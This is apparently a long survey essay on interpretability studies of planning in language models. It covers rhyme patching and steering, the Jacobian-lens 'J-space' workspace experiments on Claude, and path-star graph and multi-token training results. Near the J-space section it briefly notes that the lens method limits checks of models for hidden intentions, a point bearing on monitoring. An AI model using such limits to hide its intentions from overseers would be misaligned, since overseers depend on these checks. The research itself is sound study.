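| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

These figures are for patching every layer at the chosen position. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, patching the best layer at the line break of Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme in 63 per cent of attempts. Around layer 30, the effect moved from the last word to the line break. In later layers, patching the last word had much less influence on the rhyme.

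Ma and Rui traced this move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which at the line break attend mostly or partly to the rhyme word. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. They then replaced the output of all five heads at the line break with their output from a prompt that differed only in the rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 57 per cent of attempts, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing all the activations there. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, nor did patching feed-forward blocks at the line break, as expected if attention carries the rhyme there.

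Maar and colleagues found much the same with steering. Steering at the last word worked in all their models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 3 27B, they also blocked later tokens from attending to these positions. The model rhymed badly when both were blocked, but still did well when only one was. The line break therefore matters in normal use, but the model can rhyme well without it.

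### Whether common methods miss the plan

Jacopin argued in April 2026 that some widely used methods can't detect planning. He tried six ways of redirecting rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, including difference vectors like those of Maar and colleagues and patching like that of Ma and Rui. None made the target word the model's top prediction. Difference vectors did work on facts, changing "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39 per cent. Steering with transcoder features could redirect a rhyme. Jacopin concluded that planning doesn't correspond to a direction in the residual stream, and that researchers need transcoders to observe it.

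Results from other models contradict this as a general claim. Ma and Rui patched the residual stream of a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at the last word of the line and obtained the new rhyme in up to 66 per cent of attempts. At the line break of Gemma-3-27B, their difference vectors succeeded in 85 to 95 per cent of attempts across layers 30 to 40. Transcoder steering also intervenes in the residual stream, by adding a vector that the transcoder helps to choose. In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin limits the claim to the six methods he tested.

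Jacopin's failures probably have more to do with where he intervened and what he counted as success. His prompts ended just before the rhyme word, as in "And found a hidden passage", and he made the changes at that final token. Maar and colleagues, like Ma and Rui, made theirs at the end of the previous line. They also accepted any word with the right sound, while Jacopin required one particular word to become the top prediction, a standard he recognises was too strict. He also suggests that the methods failed because they added a new rhyme without suppressing the old one, but that can't explain all six failures, because a difference vector subtracts the old rhyme and patching overwrites it.

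His positive result has a similar problem. After "And found a hidden passage", he suppressed features for "-out" rhymes and injected one for "around" at each token of the prompt in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position but the last, where it jumped to 0.457. At that position, "around" would be the next token. Hanna and Ameisen's definition excludes this case, because a feature that promotes a word can raise its probability immediately without any plan. In the revised version, Jacopin reports that the line break has no causal effect in the two small models he studied, which agrees with what Ma and Rui found in small models.

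Jacopin proposes more broadly that a model commits to an answer in its early layers, that certain attention heads carry the commitment forward, and that no later layer corrects it. He calls this prolepsis. "Early" here refers to the layers of a single forward pass, so a model could commit early to its next word without planning the words after it.

### How planning can look both universal and rare

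The six studies use the same word for different findings:

| Study | Models | Where researchers made the change | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Planned words in about half of the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Any earlier token | No plan for the carrot rhyme, some plans in code |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Last word or line break | Some planning in every model |
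| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | The rhyme moves, with little preparation for it |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word and line break separately | A causal line break in one model |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Every token of the prompt | An effect at the final token |

Much of the difference comes from the position at which the model is changed. Changing the representation of a line's last word in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word the model has read. Any model that can rhyme, including one that improvises, will then rhyme with the new word. The same measurements fit two descriptions. Maar and colleagues describe the sound at that position as a representation of the planned rhyme. Ma and Rui describe models that depend on that position as conditioning on the rhyme word throughout, and they look for planning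 at the line break.

However, a model could plan even if the line break had no causal role. It could attend to the rhyme word each time it writes a token and choose its words accordingly, without storing the rhyme anywhere else. Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme, so their results can't show whether Llama-3.1-70B does this. One of their patched lines, from a smaller change of "bliss" to "joy", reads "until they all became a toy". It rhymes with "joy", but nothing earlier in the line seems to lead up to a toy.

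The claim that planning is universal therefore depends on the test with the first line removed. That test counts even a slight tendency of the words towards the rhyme as evidence, if it appears across many samples. Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass, because their model was already being pushed towards the new rhyme and the words had to make a further difference. They also took the model's most probable token at each step, which hides small changes in probability. Rhymes may well influence the words before them weakly in many models and strongly in few.

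This explains a good deal, but the studies still disagree about Qwen-3. Maar and colleagues find that its second lines lead towards their rhymes, while Hanna and Ameisen find little sign of this. The obvious way to settle it would be to apply both tests to the same lines, which none of the six studies does. Nobody has explained why Gemma-3-27B uses the line break while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Larger models within a family usually plan more, but size alone can't explain this difference. I put more weight on the line-break effect in Gemma-3-27B, which two teams found with different data, than on any estimate of how many models plan.

 

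### Strength, selection and the choice of rhyme

A steering experiment can fail because the intervention is too weak or too strong. When Nainani and colleagues strongly suppressed a feature for the word "for" in a piece of code, the model produced an invalid fragment of Python. The later word had disappeared and the words in between had changed, so the result technically met their definition of a plan, but they put such cases in a separate "can't say" category. In their rhyme swap, Hanna and Ameisen searched by hand for strengths that worked and settled on multiplying the old features by −3 and the new ones by 7. Multipliers like these may push a feature well outside its usual range in ordinary text, so moderate suppression is better evidence of what the model normally relies on.

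Selection can make an effect look larger or more common than it is. Jacopin's jump to 0.457 comes from one favourable example. Across 136 combinations of prompts and target rhymes, the injected word reached a probability of 0.1 in only nine, and stayed below one in a million in 98. He reports that 70 per cent of combinations peaked at the final token, but that figure includes peaks far too small to affect the text. Hanna and Ameisen ran part of their couplet analysis only on poems that the model had already rhymed correctly. The original words therefore led back to the original rhyme almost every time, and the researchers warn that this overstates how well the model had prepared those words.

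Many samples don't help much if they come from a few prompts. Ma and Rui generated 100 lines for each patching result, but from only five pairs of prompts. At the best layer of Gemma-3-27B, the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average was 48 to 78 per cent. The line-break effect is clearly real on these prompts, but its size on other poems is uncertain. Jacopin's test of which layers matter used ten couplets. The model produced two rhymes with no layers skipped, eight with layers 24 and 25 skipped, and none with layers 22 to 25 skipped. With so few couplets and such a low starting rate, it is hard to tell what any one layer contributes.

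Rhyme is also unusually easy to study. Researchers know roughly where the rhyme will fall and can check its sound in a pronouncing dictionary. Models also have features for sounds, probably because their training text contains a lot of verse. Jacopin searched about 2.5 million features of Gemma 2 2B and found no similar ones for programming or cooking. Features that seemed to represent the programming type "long" turned out to represent the ordinary adjective. A model may still plan in these areas, but researchers can't test for it by suppressing features that their tools haven't isolated.

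The mechanisms for rhyme may not apply to other tasks. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets but contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for grammatical articles and couplets, and suggest that models learn to plan piece by piece, starting with common cases where planning is worthwhile. Gemma-2-2B improvised the carrot couplet but planned parts of its code, so a model that fails a test on rhymes may still plan on other tasks.

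## Looking for components that direct other processing

Separate mechanisms for articles and rhymes could still share components, such as one that stores a target and one that directs other computations toward it. Psychologists call similar abilities in people executive functions.

A component of a network would be executive-like if it met four conditions. It would keep content in place while the network worked on something else, and it would select that content on instruction instead of filling up with whatever the text suggested. It would also supply the same content to many different tasks, and direct other processing rather than only provide it with information. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a network could have a shared store without having a controller. An office whiteboard, for example, keeps a message in place for everyone to act on, but people decide what to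 write on it.

A component that directs other processing could be spread over many layers instead of being a separate module like MuZero's search. Researchers could still identify it by ablation, which should disrupt control across many tasks while leaving routine skills intact.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed search of this kind, carried out on Anthropic's own Claude models. Its criteria come from global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's processes run in parallel and in isolation, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. The theory is meant to explain which information people are conscious of, but researchers can test its claims about organisation without settling that question.

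### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Suppose researchers nudge the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. For a small nudge the change is roughly proportional, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. The Jacobian lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

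$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by $W_U$, the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes "spider" more likely, on average across contexts. The averaging shrinks effects specific to one prompt. Suppose one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every passage, and another raises it by 20 in only one passage out of 1,000. Their average effects are 2 and 0.02. To read an activation $h$, researchers compute $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h))$, where norm is a rescaling step, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

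An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats a middle layer as if it were the last. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, compares it with the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spider" appears only after layer 26 of 34 with the logit lens, while "spiders" appears at layer 21 with the Jacobian lens and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. The comparison uses a single prompt and no intervention, so it shows only that the Jacobian lens can produce a sensible reading on a small open model.

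The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so without a limit on their number, lens directions could add up to almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, can produce with non-negative weights. The J-space component of an activation is the closest such combination. This component never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Its contents are meaningful only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones show the next token.

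The J-space is therefore not a module. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out that it shares its neurons with everything else, whereas global workspace theory, which they helped to develop, predicts dedicated neurons with long-range connections. They consider this difference an implementation detail. Their commentary is broadly favourable but not fully independent, since they discussed drafts with the researchers and some of the later experiments respond to their suggestions.

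### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether a model uses a concept, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of an activation lies along each of two lens directions. They then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with three units of "spider" and none of "ant" would end up with three units of "ant" and none of "spider".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping the model's internal "spider" direction for its "ant" direction changes the answer to "6", although neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. In 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17 per cent earlier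 in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap works only because the "spider" direction contains a little of "8".

In a similar test on reports, the researchers had the model think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and after a swap the model named rugby. This result alone doesn't show that the J-space matters more than other activations, so they also built representations of concepts without the lens and split each one into its J-space component and the remainder. In the report test, the J-space component held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and they rescaled all changes to the same size.

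| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five reports | New answer ranked first in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the most important. The remainder has some influence, but it loses nearly all of that influence when the researchers stop it from changing the J-space at later layers.

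They also swapped a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "the morning light". If the model plans backward from the rhyme, the words before it should change too, as "coming" did here. But "light" might also make "morning" more likely by association alone, a problem Maar and colleagues faced with "bathed in a golden light". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the whole line changes after such a swap, but in this example only the last two words do.

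The test of reuse comes closest to the idea of a workspace. The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 16 kinds of question, swaps at ordinary strength worked in 76 of 192 trials. They worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but only 34 of 144 for months, animals and numbers combined, and in none for numbers. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in a form that the lens directions for number words don't match.

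### What the model can do without it

A shared workspace should matter for only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text, so other activations must also have carried the language. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks, which shows that a concept can be present there without affecting what the model is doing.

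Tests of the character count that Claude keeps to predict line breaks gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

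They then removed most of the J-space's contents at once. At every position, across a band of layers, they deleted the ten strongest lens directions, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output next. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest ablation. Its performance on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and trivia questions fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

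Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. Trivia questions fit that division poorly, because many require only a single fact, and Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive. Part of the difference may be whether the model has to produce an answer or only pick one that is already on the page. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will depend on the J-space.

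### How much it holds, and for how long

About 25 lens directions are active at a typical position, more than the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that this count overstated the capacity, because several words can describe one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were present after the first few, including those it had not yet read. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. The J-space seems to hold a topic and whatever goes with it rather than many separate items.

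Demanding tasks compete for this space. The researchers had the model copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on two things. Citrus fruits and farm animals could both be present at the same word, but citrus fruits and the answer to a sum almost never were. The answer reached the top of the readings in 72 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent when the model had only the sum to do.

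Holding something in place also works differently in a transformer, which has to fetch or recreate the content at each new position in the text. While the model copied the painting sentence, fruits and animals were both present partway through "crookedly" but absent at the next word, "on". Dehaene and Naccache still describe preliminary evidence that the J-space helps carry information across gaps. In sequences where the first word determined the last, removing the J-space's contents made the model worse at supplying the last word after a long gap, but not when the two words were adjacent.

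In *J-space, open models*, Elie measured how long a nudge keeps affecting later output in six open models. At most a quarter of the immediate effect reached the next token. In longer texts, which Elie tried with two of the models, the effect kept fading with distance without levelling off. It also faded faster in the middle layers than in the early ones, which is evidence against the middle layers being specially able to hold information. But the average effect of a nudge on ordinary text may not show how long a model retains information it needs later. The evidence is also weak, because Elie isn't an expert in the field and calls the project "vibe coded", and an AI system ran the experiments almost autonomously. The project also found the division into early, middle and late layers in Qwen3-1.7B, which is consistent with Anthropic's results.

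In the brain, loops between regions sustain the workspace, and Dehaene and Naccache regard the lack of such loops in the model as a key difference. Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers can carry out the successive steps of a loop, up to the number of layers, and that attention lets the model recover earlier content instead of sustaining it. Dehaene and Naccache accept that both points reduce the difference. The reply also implies a limit on planning, because a silent chain of reasoning can't have more steps than the network has layers. The model can continue a longer chain only by writing intermediate results into the text.

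The theory also predicts ignition, in which content enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache found no evidence of this in an early draft. In a later experiment, the researchers blended the input vectors for two country names in varying proportions. Activations in the early layers followed the proportions, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network they settled sharply on one country or the other. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that this shows only a model settling on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. His reading fits the data. Activations outside the J-space also settled on one country, though slightly later and less sharply, so the experiment doesn't show that a gate controls entry to the J-space.

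### Whether a model can control or monitor its own activations

One of the four conditions for an executive-like component is that it selects content when instructed to. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the painting sentence, "orange" appeared in its J-space. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, and "seven" appeared in later layers. These words did not appear when the prompt left out the fruit or the sum.

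This result is much less impressive because merely mentioning the fruit or the sum, with no instruction to think about it, had almost the same effect. Telling the model not to think about a topic left that topic about as active as merely mentioning it did. The models clearly showed some control only when the prompt described the topic as irrelevant to the task, which reduced the topic's presence well below the level of a bare mention in every model tested.

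This control also seems limited to the J-space. When the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python, "Python" became much more prominent in the J-space, but the model didn't change the way it represented the code. A probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly responded to the imagined Python, though it responded strongly to real Python code.

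Self-monitoring is harder to establish. In one experiment, the researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought into its activations, and added the "lightning" direction while it processed the question. The model later named lightning as the injected thought, without using the word earlier in its answer. It named the right concept in 54 per cent of trials. That rate fell to 9 per cent when the researchers disabled the one per cent of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-space content, but did not fall when they disabled random heads.

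However, this experiment doesn't show that the model can distinguish an injected concept from one of its own. When the researchers injected no concept and began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", which was already in its J-space while it read the question. The model apparently names whatever is in its J-space. Hoel criticizes Anthropic's earlier work on introspection more broadly, arguing that simpler explanations fit better once researchers add proper controls.

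Another experiment looked for signs that a model notices its own failures. The researchers told it not to think about one of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The concept appeared in the J-space anyway in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the same model before post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested looking for error monitoring of this kind. But the instruction alone might produce these words, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The model almost never suppressed the concept, so the researchers couldn't check whether the words disappear when suppression succeeds.

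Even a real warning signal may have no effect. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 choices such as animal welfare against cheaper food, then wrote the opening of its answer so that it picked the option it had earlier rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet the model went on to argue for the imposed option in 88 per cent of cases. When the imposed opening was a factual error or gave someone else an implausible preference, the model argued for it only 3 per cent of the time. If a component monitors and directs other processing, its objection should lead to a correction, which usually did not happen when the opening contradicted the model's own preference.

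### Whether the result follows from the method

Hoel mainly argues that the J-space can't serve as a scientific measure of consciousness. The lens measures how strongly activations dispose a model to produce particular words, which he calls "smeared reportability". He argues that Anthropic dropped the parts of workspace theory that language models plainly lack, such as separate modules and recurrent loops, and kept the parts that naturally accompany reportability. If the prediction about a mental state and the evidence for it both come from reports, no result can contradict the theory. He suggests that the J-space could equally be an "inner monologue", or just the steady conversion of internal processing into output.

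The charge has force against conclusions about consciousness, on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position, but it is weaker against their claims about how the model works. They accept that some link between the lens and verbal reports follows from the method, but other results could have turned out differently. The definition of the "French" direction does not guarantee that it will change which author a model names without changing its Spanish prose, since the model produces both as words. Nor does the method guarantee that the number of characters in a line will be absent from the J-space while the model uses that count to decide where to break the line.

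Starting from words limits what the search could find. The basic lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". The researchers built an extended version that can read such words, but it could still miss a control signal that corresponds to no word or phrase. They regard the J-space as an incomplete picture of whatever workspace the model has. This also limits how well the lens can be used to check models for hidden intentions.

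### Controller, shared store or words about to be said

In the last few layers, the lens does read words the model is about to say. The clearest evidence that the middle layers differ comes from an experiment on avoiding a word. The model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating "France" late in the J-space's range of layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Ablating it early left naming largely intact but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Ablating another country instead did much less harm. If the early representation only prepared the model to say "France", removing it should have made avoidance easier. The model apparently uses it to determine which word to avoid.

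The findings fit a shared store better than either alternative, at least for content such as countries and the intermediate steps in answering a question. Different computations can use the same entry, and changing the entry changes their results. Some entries also work like instructions. In one test, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice depending on whether the last result had made it happy or sad. The J-space held words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping them reversed the choice.

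A stored instruction can direct processing without a central controller. Finding a controller would require identifying the mechanism that selects what enters the store, which Gurnee and colleagues haven't done. In the network's weights, J-space directions connect strongly to the parts of attention that carry content between positions, and less strongly to the parts that determine which positions to attend to. J-space directions therefore seem to mainly represent the content being carried, while much of the selection of positions depends on other activations.

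Finding such a store doesn't mean that a model has a general ability to plan, because separate mechanisms for articles, rhymes and arithmetic could all write to it and read from it. Evidence for a controller would be a set of components that select what to load into the store, on instruction, in many unrelated tasks. Removing these components would disrupt that selection, but the model would still be able to use information that researchers put in the store themselves.

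## Measuring what planning adds to a language model's abilities

Whether a model has a controller may not determine whether it can solve problems that call for a plan, so researchers have to give it such problems and count its successes. In *Can an A.I. Make Plans?*, an article for The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2024) argued that language models would never be able to plan. He started from failures of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, that Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research had presented in a talk. Bubeck's team gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. GPT-4 got it wrong. The total has to rise by 14, which is two more sevens, so the 4 should become a 6. The team also asked for a poem whose last line reversed the first. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to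 end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

In both tasks, a person would check where a choice leads before making it. Newport wrote that language models can't do this because they are "static and feedforward", and that neither size nor training would change this.

Newport's description fits a single forward pass, though a fixed number of layers may be enough for a short plan. It doesn't fit a model that writes out its reasoning, because the sampling loop feeds each token back into the network, as one of his readers pointed out in a comment. Newport expected progress from combining language models with separate planning programs. His claim therefore needs to be tested on each of these arrangements.

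### A graph on which the first step is the hard one

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that a model can solve only by looking ahead. The task uses a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length extend from a start point and the goal is at the end of one of them. In a small invented example, one arm runs 4 → 7 → 2 → 9 and the other 4 → 1 → 8 → 5. The model is given only the six connections in random order (8→5, 4→7, 2→9, 1→8, 7→2, 4→1), followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 5. It must write the path 4, 1, 8, 5.

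The first step is hard to find from the start because 7 and 1 both come directly after 4, and each leads to exactly one further point. Working backward from 5 is easy because only 8 leads to 5 and only 1 leads to 8, so two lookups give the first step.

In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it, a practice called teacher forcing. To predict 8, it has "4, 1" as input and only needs to find the connection that begins with 1. To predict 5, it only needs to find the connection that begins with 8. It can get both right without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

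Once the model has learned this shortcut, it can learn to look ahead only from the first step, and it learns very little from that. For example, if it must find the right chain of five lookups and has ten kinds to try at each stage, only one of 100,000 possible chains works. A chain with four correct lookups scores no better than a chain with none, so training can't improve the model gradually.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a model with a different design, on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the path about $1/d$ of the time, where $d$ is the number of arms. A model that picks an arm at random and follows it to the end would score the same. To confirm that the models were doing this, the researchers supplied a first step onto a random arm. The models followed that arm almost every time, whether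 or not it led to the goal.

The task isn't too difficult for these networks. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, even small models learned it. They also tried replacing the answer so far with meaningless tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The model then learned some of the easier graphs, and it learned to predict the later points on the path sooner than the earlier ones. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) points out that this second method works inconsistently, so the reversed paths are the better evidence.

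Yann LeCun and others have made a more familiar objection to next-token prediction, which is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains at least one error about 87 per cent of the time. But a model with that problem may have learned a good plan that it fails to carry out, whereas on the path-star task the model has learned no plan and goes wrong at the first step.

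*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the task as a textbook adversarial example and attributes the failure to how training proceeds under the next-token objective. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose a similar problem, though they admit this is hard to test. An author may choose a character's backstory to set up the ending, but a model would learn to deduce the ending from the backstory and never learn to choose the backstory well. I expect training to give more partial credit on most text than it does on these graphs. A model that represents the coming noun only roughly still predicts "an" a little better, which may be why models trained on text do learn short plans such as "an accountant".

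### Training on more than the next token

If training hides the intermediate steps, one remedy is to ask for several of them at once. In multi-token prediction, a network with $k$ outputs predicts the next $k$ tokens from the same text. Training reduces its average error over all positions, and the error at position $t$ is

$$\ell_t=-\frac{\log p_1(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})+\dots+\log p_k(x_{t+k}\mid x_{\le t})}{k}.$$

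With $k=1$ this is ordinary next-token prediction. With $k=2$, a model that has to choose between 7 and 1 in the small graph must also predict 8. It can find 8 with one lookup from the goal, so training rewards it for half of the solution, and it can then learn the other half.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested multi-token prediction on graphs with two arms. With half a million training examples, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent, although the model still wrote one token at a time when tested. They also proved that the extra prediction trains a simplified two-layer network to work backwards without being told to. The first layer learns to attend to the goal, and the second layer then finds the point that leads to it.

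Blocking the shortcut accounts for only part of the gain from multi-token training. Huang and colleagues also built graphs that branch at every point, so the previous step never determines the next one. On these graphs, next-token training did improve with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings.

Other objectives do better on the same kind of graph. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains a model to predict the order in which tokens will appear, and the model solved a five-armed graph on which multi-token prediction failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next activations. With 200,000 training examples, the network solved nearly every graph with up to seven arms. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes the training text rather than the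 objective, inserting a piece of the later path before the model needs it. On longer paths, choosing that piece at random worked better than using a fixed one.

The graphs were built to make next-token prediction fail, so other tasks are a better test of what these methods add. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to satisfy a set of logical conditions at once, so the first value it writes must be compatible with all the later ones. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) used Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks.

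| Task | Next-token training | Best alternative | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 87.5% (seven tokens) | Huang and colleagues |
| Countdown | 60.3% | 64.9% (seven tokens) | Huang and colleagues |
| Countdown, different set-up | 33.1% | 58.7% (next activations) | *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers* |
| Blocksworld | 77.9% | 85.7% (two tokens, six extra layers) | *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability* |
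| Ordinary language benchmarks | 58.8% | 59.2% (next activations) | *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers* |

The last row shows only a tiny difference between models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. The new objective also made the model slightly worse at predicting the next token. The Blocksworld gain may come partly from the added layers, because two-token training with a single extra layer reached only 79.3 per cent. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues likewise judge that multi-token training reduces short-sightedness only modestly.

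Few of these studies equalise the computation used in training. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) is an exception, as it gave every competing method at least as much computation as its own model, which adds a second network that reads the text backwards from the end. The model did well on smaller star graphs, but *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers* found that it began to fail on graphs with seven arms, and left it out of the larger experiments because it needed too much computation.

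### How many steps fit into one pass

In theory, a model can look many steps ahead in a single pass. Suppose the activations for each point record which points it leads to. One layer can combine "1 leads to 8" with "8 leads to 5" and record that 1 leads to 5. The next layer can join two stretches of that length, and so on. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found trained transformers using a path-merging procedure of this kind. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that, beyond a minimum depth, each added layer can double the distance a model looks ahead, so eight doublings would cover 256 connections.

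Actual models manage far less. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how long the arms of a star graph can be before models fail to pick the right first step. They asked only for that step and trained each model on arms of one length. By their count, the small graph above has depth three, because each arm has three points beyond the start.

| Model | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
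| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Models trained to write out the backward search | 20, the most the researchers tried |

Xu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's written reasoning for this test. Without examples in the prompt, the model reached a depth of only five. The figures are generous, because a model passes at a given depth if it does detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms.

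The small transformer's success at depth three is consistent with the complete failure Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. Their arms had at least four points, and at four the small transformer failed too, even with more layers. Larger models mostly gained the ability to handle more arms. GPT-4o is vastly bigger than the small transformer, and the extra size let it handle two more steps.

The limit seems to come mainly from the difficulty of discovering the procedure. Models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on depths of six, seven or eight never did better than chance, yet models trained on depth five could do better than chance at depths up to eight. According to Xu and colleagues, small transformers that other researchers trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly. A mixture lets the model learn two steps first, then extend the same procedure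 to three. However, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that its models had more trouble learning the task as graphs grew, and that making the models larger didn't help.

Results are similar for questions that require chaining facts together. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models to answer questions that require two, three or four facts in a row. The models learned to answer in one pass, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Starting with easier examples reduced the data requirement but didn't remove it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to models including GPT-4o. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes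 combine an invented fact with a real one.

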